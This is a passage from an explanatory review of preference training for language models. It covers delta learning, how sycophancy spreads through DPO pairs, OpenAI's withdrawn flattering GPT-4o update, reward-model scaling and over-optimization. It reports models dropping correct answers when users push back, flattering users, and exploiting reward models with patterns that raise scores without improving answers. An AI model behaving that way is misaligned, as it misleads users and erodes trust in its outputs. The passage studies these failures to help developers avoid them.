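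The largest test started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on the Allen Institute's original comparisons raised the average to 63.0. Those comparisons used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of judgements from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge, and the average rose to 63.4. Even pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter versions raised the average from 57.2 to 59.3, although the better of those two models averaged only 45.8.

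Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, was better than the checkpoint at competition mathematics. It scored 63.1 on the MATH test against the checkpoint's 31.2, so some of the improvement in mathematics could have come from its better solutions. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, gives clearer evidence that the comparison itself helped. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 there, about ten points below the checkpoint, but training the checkpoint to prefer that model's answers to those of the 0.5-billion-parameter version raised the checkpoint's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

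To test how large the difference in quality needs to be, Geng and colleagues made comparisons from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's average score rose with the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers until that gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a version with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The team suggests that these rejected answers were so much better than the trained model's own that training it to avoid them suppressed good behaviour.

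### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, used here to sort points into two classes. Each point x is a list of d random numbers, and its true class depends on which side of a plane it falls. An arrow θ* at right angles to the plane describes the correct rule. Any other model is an arrow θ, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*:

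accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

A student with 80% accuracy is 36° away from θ*. Suppose that it learns from two teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, which are 54° and 72° away. For each point, training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all points, the update moves the student in the direction

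θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the better teacher's arrow and θ_r the worse teacher's, both of length 1. The part of this difference that points along θ* is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever θ_c is the more accurate teacher, however poor both teachers are.

The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which could cancel the benefit if they reinforced the student's own errors. This rarely happens, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student.

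The proof guarantees an improvement, but the improvement can be very small. If all the errors are perpendicular, the best stopping point takes this student from 80% to only about 80.2%. Beyond that point accuracy falls, because the student takes on more of the teachers' errors. If training never stopped, the student would end up pointing along θ_c − θ_r, with an accuracy of 57%, worse than either teacher. Language models improved much more in the experiments, perhaps because the differences between a larger and a smaller model of one family are less random than the errors in the proof.

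### When the quality of the chosen answer matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint but reached a different conclusion. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers and corrects for length. On the UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen answers from the second-lowest quality level to the highest raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answers were kept at the highest level, varying the rejected answers moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

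The rejected answers can drop out of the training almost completely. Pan and colleagues analysed a form of DPO in which the student itself keeps writing the rejected answers as it trains. The average gradient over a model's own answers is zero, because its probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

When β is small, every pair has about the same weight, so the rejected term averages out and leaves only the gradient for imitating the chosen answers. In the experiment, as this predicts, DPO with a small β scored close to SFT on the chosen answers (37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2), and both scored far above the checkpoint (12.7).

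These results are compatible with delta learning, because imitation still worked well in Pan and colleagues' setting, where a model judge rated the chosen answers much better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers matters, but only until it reaches the student's own level. Contrast seems to add most when a developer has no better answers for the student to imitate, or when the student has already learned what it can by imitation, as in Olmo 3.

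### Learning unintended differences

Two models that differ in ability will also differ in other ways, and the loss does not distinguish between these differences. The most visible one is length. Qwen3 32B writes longer answers than Qwen3 0.6B, and Ettinger and colleagues found that models trained on such pairs of answers often became much wordier. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, they kept only those chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens.

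A difference is harder for a developer to filter out when no single pair shows it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The test used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study answered correctly. After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

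For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. About half of the DPO pairs came from the two Qwen3 models, and a GPT model had judged most of the others. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone raised the rate to 38.1%, while training on the judged pairs raised it to 21.1%.

Blank and colleagues then searched the comparisons for answers that gave in to the user. Only 4% of the comparisons contained more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. In all 11, both answers did as the user asked, and the chosen one was better written or more complete. They also used a language model judge to identify answers that endorsed the user's opinion, which were slightly less common among the chosen answers (5.9%) than among the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one of the two answers accepted a false claim by the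 user, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. A person reading the dataset would have expected it to make the model less sycophantic.

The source of the answers explains the result better than their visible content. On the same test, Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the smaller model's answers, its rate fell from 12.5% to 0.6%. But the student also learned to answer like a very weak model, so swapping the labels is not a remedy. Its accuracy on the full set of questions dropped from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many of its answers hit the length limit before naming an option.

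Imitation transferred less of the behaviour. SFT on the chosen answers from the whole comparison set raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that use both good and bad answers raised it to between 32% and 45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO's loss. As with the headings, contrast also made the student exceed its teacher, and the student trained on the Qwen3 pairs gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3 32B.

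### Predicting the student from its teachers

The mathematics of DPO suggests which property of the teachers should matter. Let C(y | x) be the probability that the teacher for chosen answers writes y, and R(y | x) the same for the other teacher. Two answers y and y′ can appear together in a comparison in two ways. The probability that y is the chosen answer and y′ the rejected one is C(y | x) · R(y′ | x), and the probability of the reverse is C(y′ | x) · R(y | x). The odds that y is the chosen one are therefore

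[C(y | x) / R(y | x)] ÷ [C(y′ | x) / R(y′ | x)]

In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two rewards. The reward that fits the labels is then

r(x, y) = log [C(y | x) / R(y | x)]

plus a constant. DPO trains the model to adopt this reward, so the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [C(y | x) / R(y | x)]^(1/β)

which Pan and colleagues derive directly from the loss.

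Now take a prompt in which a user objects to a correct answer. Let s_C and s_R be the teachers' probabilities of giving in, and suppose that the ratio C/R is the same for every answer that gives in and the same for every answer that does not. Adding up the answers of each kind gives

log-odds of student giving in = log-odds of reference model giving in + (1/β) · [ln(s_C / s_R) − ln((1 − s_C) / (1 − s_R))]

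For the two Qwen3 models, ln(s_C / s_R) is 3.12 and the last term is only −0.14. The log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates therefore accounts for nearly all of the predicted change when both teachers are rarely sycophantic.

This derivation applies to prompts in the training data, which contained no such objections, so Blank and colleagues had to assume that the student would apply the learned difference to new situations. They tested the prediction by training 15 students on pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). All the students below started at a rate of 12.5%.

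| Chosen answers from (rate) | Rejected answers from (rate) | ln(s_C / s_R) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.12 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.41 | 28.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.54 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.23 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.54 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.12 | 0.6% |

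The chosen teacher's sycophancy rate alone is a poor guide to how much the student's rate will change. OLMo 2 7B gave in nearly seven times as often as Qwen3 4B, but training the student to prefer its answers raised the student's rate much less, because the model it was paired with was also sycophantic. The OLMo 2 pairs also help separate sycophancy from ability, since the larger model is less sycophantic. Preferring the larger model's answers left the student's rate about the same, while preferring the smaller model's answers raised it.

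Some results don't fit the formula. Qwen3 14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring its answers nearly doubled the rate at which the student gave in. The formula also predicts that swapping the labels produces an equal and opposite change in log-odds, but the changes in the first and last rows of the table were +1.46 and −3.16. The log-ratio is a useful warning sign for a developer choosing teachers, but it can't precisely predict the result.

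A model's measured sycophancy also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo 3 model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, which left almost no room for an increase. On those objections, Qwen3 0.6B was the more sycophantic teacher, at 59.1% against 54.0% for Qwen3 32B.

### Why filtering failed

Goodfire's probe method had worked well against harmful compliance in OLMo 2. Blank and colleagues used it to try to remove the cause of sycophancy, but removing as many as 60,000 comparisons had little effect.

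They also looked for pairs that might carry more of the signal. They instructed a model to yield to social pressure and scored each pair by how much this raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones. The same selection method worked on an older comparison set that did not use a fixed pair of teachers.

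In the OLMo 2 case, the top-ranked pairs openly favoured compliance over refusal, so removing them took away most of the cause. In the Qwen3 pairs, the same two models wrote every chosen and rejected answer, and each pair seems to contain a little evidence of the difference between them. Ranking the pairs then mostly sorts noise. The student's rate depended on how many pairs it saw:

| Random Qwen3 pairs used | Student's sycophancy rate |
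|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The dataset had about 125,000 such pairs. Even if a filter had removed 60,000 of them and nothing else, the remaining 65,000 would have been enough to produce the behaviour at a rate of roughly 30%. To eliminate the behaviour by filtering, a developer would have to discard most of the pairs, along with most of what they teach about mathematics and coding.

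### The contrary result from Tülu 3

Training on comparisons does not always make a model more sycophantic. In the released checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, the rate of sycophancy fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO, and then to 5.3% after reinforcement learning. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from Tülu 3's comparisons but replaced the answers, which had come from many models and been judged, with answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these pairs raised the rate to 27.0%, and DPO on Olmo 3's own comparison set raised it to 28.6%.

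The difference must therefore come from the answers or the way the pairs were labelled, not from the prompts or the starting checkpoint. But the public data does not show which model wrote each Tülu 3 answer, so Blank and colleagues could not calculate the log-ratio. Judged pairs from a varied pool can still raise the rate, as they did in Olmo 3, to 21.1%. Larger models are often more sycophantic, and a judge that looks for quality will tend to choose their answers.

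The new pairs also had the opposite effect when the user named a wrong answer. Tülu 3's rate on those objections fell from 71.4% to 59.7%, about as much as with the original comparisons. This is consistent with the log-ratio, because Qwen3 32B was the less sycophantic teacher on these objections.

Blank and colleagues recommend pairing teachers with similar sycophancy rates. This can be difficult because delta learning needs teachers of different ability, and teachers that differ in ability often differ in sycophancy too. OLMo 2 32B and 7B are an encouraging exception. The student trained to prefer the 32B model's answers scored 57.6% on the full set of factual questions, almost the same as the 57.7% from the Qwen3 pairs, with less than a third of the sycophancy. This is only one short-answer test, so it is not enough to show that such pairs would match the Qwen3 pairs in mathematics or coding.

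### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

User feedback can cause a similar problem more directly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

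OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score each answer during reinforcement learning, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

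Adding a feedback signal can reverse a preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the feedback signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the feedback signal 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and every update then makes flattery more likely.

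OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the change. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the user results. Those results came partly from the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing the update's faults.

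OpenAI's account does not establish that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI published no sycophancy rates, reward weights or results from retraining without the new signal. The case is also weak evidence about preference comparisons, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer. It does not show the kind of transfer that Blank and colleagues found, either. If users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI says, the feedback itself rewarded agreement, whereas the Olmo 3 comparisons had no visible preference for it.

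## Does more preference data keep helping?

In pretraining, more data helps in a predictable way. Over a wide range of sizes, the loss L on held-out text follows a power law,

L = c · X^α

where X is the number of parameters, training tokens or computing operations, c is a constant and α is a small negative number. If α were −0.1, each doubling of X would lower the loss by about 7%, however large X already was. Developers can fit this curve on small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one.

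Researchers have found nothing as dependable for preference comparisons. More comparisons have more effect. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the student model kept getting more sycophantic as the number of pairs rose to 100,000. Whether more comparisons also keep improving a model depends on what researchers measure and on three possible limits: noisy labels, narrow prompts, and a reward model whose flaws the language model learns to exploit.

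### Reward-model accuracy

The easiest thing to measure is how often a reward model agrees with human choices it has not seen. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic. For the comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted

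accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. A reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would therefore match about 72% of new choices, where guessing would match 50%.

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the same paper gives log(64) as about 4.2, so the logarithm is natural. Doubling the comparisons therefore adds 0.015 × ln 2 = 0.0104, or about one percentage point, and doubling the parameters adds about half a point.

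Earlier work on summaries found nearly the same rate, an estimated 1.1% per doubling up to about 65,000 comparisons, which Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. In their own tests on four public datasets, the gains varied and were largest on SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, where doubling the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. On all four datasets, reward models with 7 billion parameters gained less from a doubling than smaller ones did.

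When each doubling of the data adds a fixed gain, each further gain takes twice as many new comparisons as the last. Under Bai and colleagues' formula, the first extra point takes about 80,000 new comparisons, the second 160,000 and the third 320,000. Reaching 80% would take more than 16 million, which is a long extrapolation from a formula fitted to fewer than 100,000 helpfulness comparisons.

The formula also failed on other data. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. Even on their own data, the trend was less regular when they mixed helpfulness comparisons with comparisons about harm.

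A much larger dataset produced smooth scaling, but only for some abilities. *WorldPM* (2025) describes models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at detecting deceptive features in answers as data and model size increased. On questions with objectively correct answers, only the larger models improved. Agreement with the subjective preferences of small groups of people or AI judges showed no scaling trend. One plausible reason is that tastes differ, so millions of judgements from one community do little to predict what another prefers.

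In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models are first pretrained to tell the outputs of different language models apart. Their validation loss also follows a power law in both model size and compute, which makes their training more like ordinary pretraining. The result does not show that gains from more human comparisons follow the same law, or that a language model trained with the reward model improves at the same rate.

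### Noisy labels

Disagreement between judges limits how accurately a reward model can predict their labels. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Suppose every pair has a correct ordering and each judge independently finds it with probability q. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 63% agreement means q is about 0.76. A perfect reward model would match only 76% of the crowdworkers' labels, and no amount of data would bring it to 80%. The actual limit is probably somewhat higher, because the 63% comes from about 320 pairs that seem to have been harder than average.

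Random errors do less damage to a reward model's ranking than one might expect. If a judge prefers answer A with probability P and someone flips a fraction p of the labels at random, the labels favour A with probability

P′ = p + (1 − 2p) · P

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but 30% of the labels are flipped at random. A then wins 62% of the labels, so a reward model with enough data will still rank A first. But in the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap between the answers falls from 1.39 to 0.49, so the language model will move less towards A unless the developer lowers the KL penalty. Each label is also less informative. When two answers are close, estimating the preference equally well with 30% of labels flipped takes about 1 / (1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 6 times as many labels.

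Shen, Sharma and Qin tested this by flipping labels in the four datasets. They report that performance held up until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, but with 30% flipped, the reward models kept only 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. A model that began at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be at 55%, barely better than guessing. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons. Its predictions were also among the quickest to move towards 50% as noise increased, which suggests that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with.

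More preference data averages out annotators' random errors but reinforces the errors they share. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The resulting reward models strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to an answer that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, and the reward models had been trained only on text by language models, so the unfamiliar source may explain part of the mistake. But collecting more judgements from people who don't check facts will not teach a reward model to check them.

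### Narrow prompts and the content of the pairs

A dataset can also grow without covering new questions. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models for mathematics and compared adding questions to the training set with adding solutions to the same questions. The data comprised 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each. For a training set of a given size, reward models trained on more questions were better at picking a correct solution from a group, and their advantage was larger when the group was larger.

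A small preference dataset that suits the task can work better than a much larger one. Shen, Sharma and Qin also tested their reward models on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This result presumably concerns safety, because HH-RLHF was the best dataset for reasoning at every size they tried. It does not show that SafeRLHF is better overall. On most tasks, enlarging a dataset did not improve the score, and sometimes lowered it.

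A developer can also build comparisons around the behaviour they should teach. An answer may win because it cites its sources, explains them clearly or is simply longer, and the label does not show which. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, start from an explicit criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and a pool of models writes 20 answers to each.
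2. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 on the criterion. In a separate request that does not mention the criterion, it scores the answer's overall quality.
3. The team keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion also tend to have higher overall quality.
4. For each possible pair, the team divides the gap in criterion scores by whichever of the two gaps is larger, and discards the pair if the result is below 0.6.

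If the chosen answer leads by 4 points on the criterion and 3 overall, the ratio is 1 and the pair can stay. If it leads by 2 on the criterion and 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that something else explains most of the difference.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with DPO on 20,000 such pairs, and another copy on 35,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset.

| Test | Before DPO | 35,000 human pairs | 20,000 criterion pairs |
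|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Harder instructions (IFBench) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

The criterion pairs also gave better results on all four tests with the 14-billion-parameter model. But on the smaller model, the margins outside creative writing were only two or three points, and each result comes from a single training run. The method also still depended on human judgement, because Wang and colleagues extracted its criteria from the 35,000 human comparisons.

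Careful selection seems to explain much of the gain. Pairs drawn at random from the same pool of answers raised the IFBench score only to 29.7. On a test of Chinese legal practice, random pairs lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 41.3 to 33.4, while selected pairs based on Chinese statutes raised it to 47.9. General human comparisons did not always transfer to law, and the HelpSteer3 pairs lowered the score on a second legal test from 55.6 to 45.0.

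Criterion pairs have diminishing returns too. With the number of criteria fixed at 5,000, about 3,000 pairs matched 5,000 human ones on IFBench, and 6,500 slightly outperformed 10,000. Increasing the number of pairs to between 10,000 and 13,000 added very little. The pairs can also be expensive for AI-generated data. A medical set of 2,000 pairs took 5.38 million judge calls and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900, or $0.80 to $0.95 a pair.

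### Over-optimization

Even with an accurate reward model, training can make a language model's answers worse, because reinforcement learning also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the reward score keeps rising while true quality falls. This over-optimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

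Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called it the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

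They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, without any further training. The other was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − β d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is not the KL penalty. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, drops to 0.8 when d is 4, and returns to its starting level of zero when d is 5. If a better proxy halved β to 0.1, the peak would be twice as high and at twice the distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

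Simple noise in the proxy's scores cannot explain the decline. If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, true quality would keep rising, half as fast as the score. Because it eventually fell, the proxy's errors must follow a more harmful pattern. For example, the proxy might give very high scores to a few kinds of bad answer.

More comparisons raised the peak and reduced over-optimization, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not help, while four times as much new data helped substantially, so the small datasets lacked information, not just training steps. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends with reward model size but no equally clean trend with the amount of data. In their setup, a KL penalty did not raise the peak and had the same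 effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

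Bai and colleagues found signs of over-optimization with human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two reward models' scores were similar until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimization.

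To fix this, they collected new comparisons roughly every week on answers from the latest models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants, and an experiment with the dataset size held fixed supported the result. New comparisons can help more than the same number of old ones because they cover the answers the model now writes.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the law for data that Gao and colleagues could not find. They argue that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

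√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows.

The argument treats alignment as picking the best item from a random sample. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, which grows very slowly with m. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they give no information about any others. If a fraction p of those answers suits a given prompt, the data helps to choose among roughly 2pM candidates. The budget sets a separate limit, because a model that may diverge by K can do little better than choose the best of e^K answers. The smaller limit applies:

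gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Suppose p is 0.01 and the budget is large. The gain is then at most 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37%. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing the budget beyond ln(201), or about 5.3, cannot raise the limit and only adds to the risk of over-optimization.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and made 300 pairs of answers for each, which gave training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

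For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons came by about 10,000. Doubling the largest dataset to 600,000 would add less than a tenth as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

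The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the square-root form. A plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it fitted slightly better than the square-root form when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The square-root form had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

The experiment also increased the number of prompts and comparisons together, from two prompts to 1,000, so it cannot separate the effect of more judgements from that of wider prompt coverage. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold model, which a developer working with human preferences does not have. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model, so the law remains untested for ordinary RLHF with human labels.

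### Why RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining

Hou and colleagues trained language models with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters and concluded that RLHF benefits less from extra resources than pretraining does. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward rose throughout training, but its mathematics and coding scores improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

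Using more compute in other ways helped only modestly. The model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks after SFT. The table shows its average after PPO, by reward model size and number of answers generated per prompt.

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model helped with reasoning but did worse than the smaller one on a test of general preferences, perhaps because it had fitted noise in its training data. Larger language models also gained less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the language model grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. The stronger models may have had less room to improve, but the result doesn't suggest that scale makes RLHF more effective.

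The difference from pretraining probably comes from the source of the training signal. Each new pretraining document provides more tokens that a person wrote, whereas a new RLHF prompt adds no human judgement because the same reward model scores every answer. More prompts and longer training therefore increase optimization pressure without adding information to the reward model, and Aouad and colleagues' law predicts a plateau in that situation.

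ByteDance's experience fits this explanation. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added 5 million prompts to an existing set of 1 million. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, had the same overall score as before, 37.7. On about 90% of the new prompts, the grading model rated the language model's answers above the reference answers. The team read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer.

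The ByteDance team then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, which were harder and less open to this kind of exploitation, and trained on coding and mathematics first. The score rose to 38.8. Performance was worse when the team kept 20% or 50%. The answers also became less varied during training, which the team considers a second obstacle to scaling.

How long training kept helping depended on the source of the reward. Test scores rose throughout the run when programs checked the answers. They rose for about 2,800 steps when a model compared each answer with a known correct one, and began to fall after about 2,100 steps when the reward came from a model trained on preference comparisons. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always plateau, but a plateau is hardest to avoid in tasks such as creative writing, which have no correct answer to check against.

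## How does preference training depend on the fine-tuning before it?

Preference training starts from the model produced by SFT, so how much a comparison helps depends on the demonstrations that came before it. Developers often pay for demonstrations and comparisons from the same budget.

### Splitting an annotation budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) looked for the best split between demonstrations and comparisons across more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, each using 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples, and comparisons made up the rest. They ran SFT on the demonstrations, then DPO on the comparisons. The main experiments started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and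 solving school mathematics problems. Each run used data for only one task, so gains could not come from another task's data.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew, larger shares of comparisons did better, and three comparisons for every demonstration was often a good ratio.

On every task except instruction-following, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) worked about as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). In mathematics, one reason may be that the larger set repeated problems, since GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems and 15,000 demonstrations would include two answers to each on average. Even the best split between demonstrations and comparisons did only modestly better in mathematics than demonstrations alone.

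Demonstrations and comparisons can differ in price, which a count of examples ignores. When the team had GPT-4o produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, the paper cites prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. At the GPT-4o prices, spending a quarter of a $10 budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons would buy about 1,090 demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons. Computing time adds little to the cost, since fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour.

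Raghavendra and colleagues also plotted their results at other prices, with demonstrations costing from ten times as much as comparisons to a fifth as much. After some initial SFT, the money was usually better spent on comparisons. Demonstrations did better when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

However, the price of a mathematics comparison leaves out the cost of the demonstrations used for earlier fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored answers from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that had already been trained on 1,000 demonstrations, because the team wanted a model with some mathematical ability. Those demonstrations would cost $2.30, nearly a quarter of the $10 budget above.

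### How much the exact split matters

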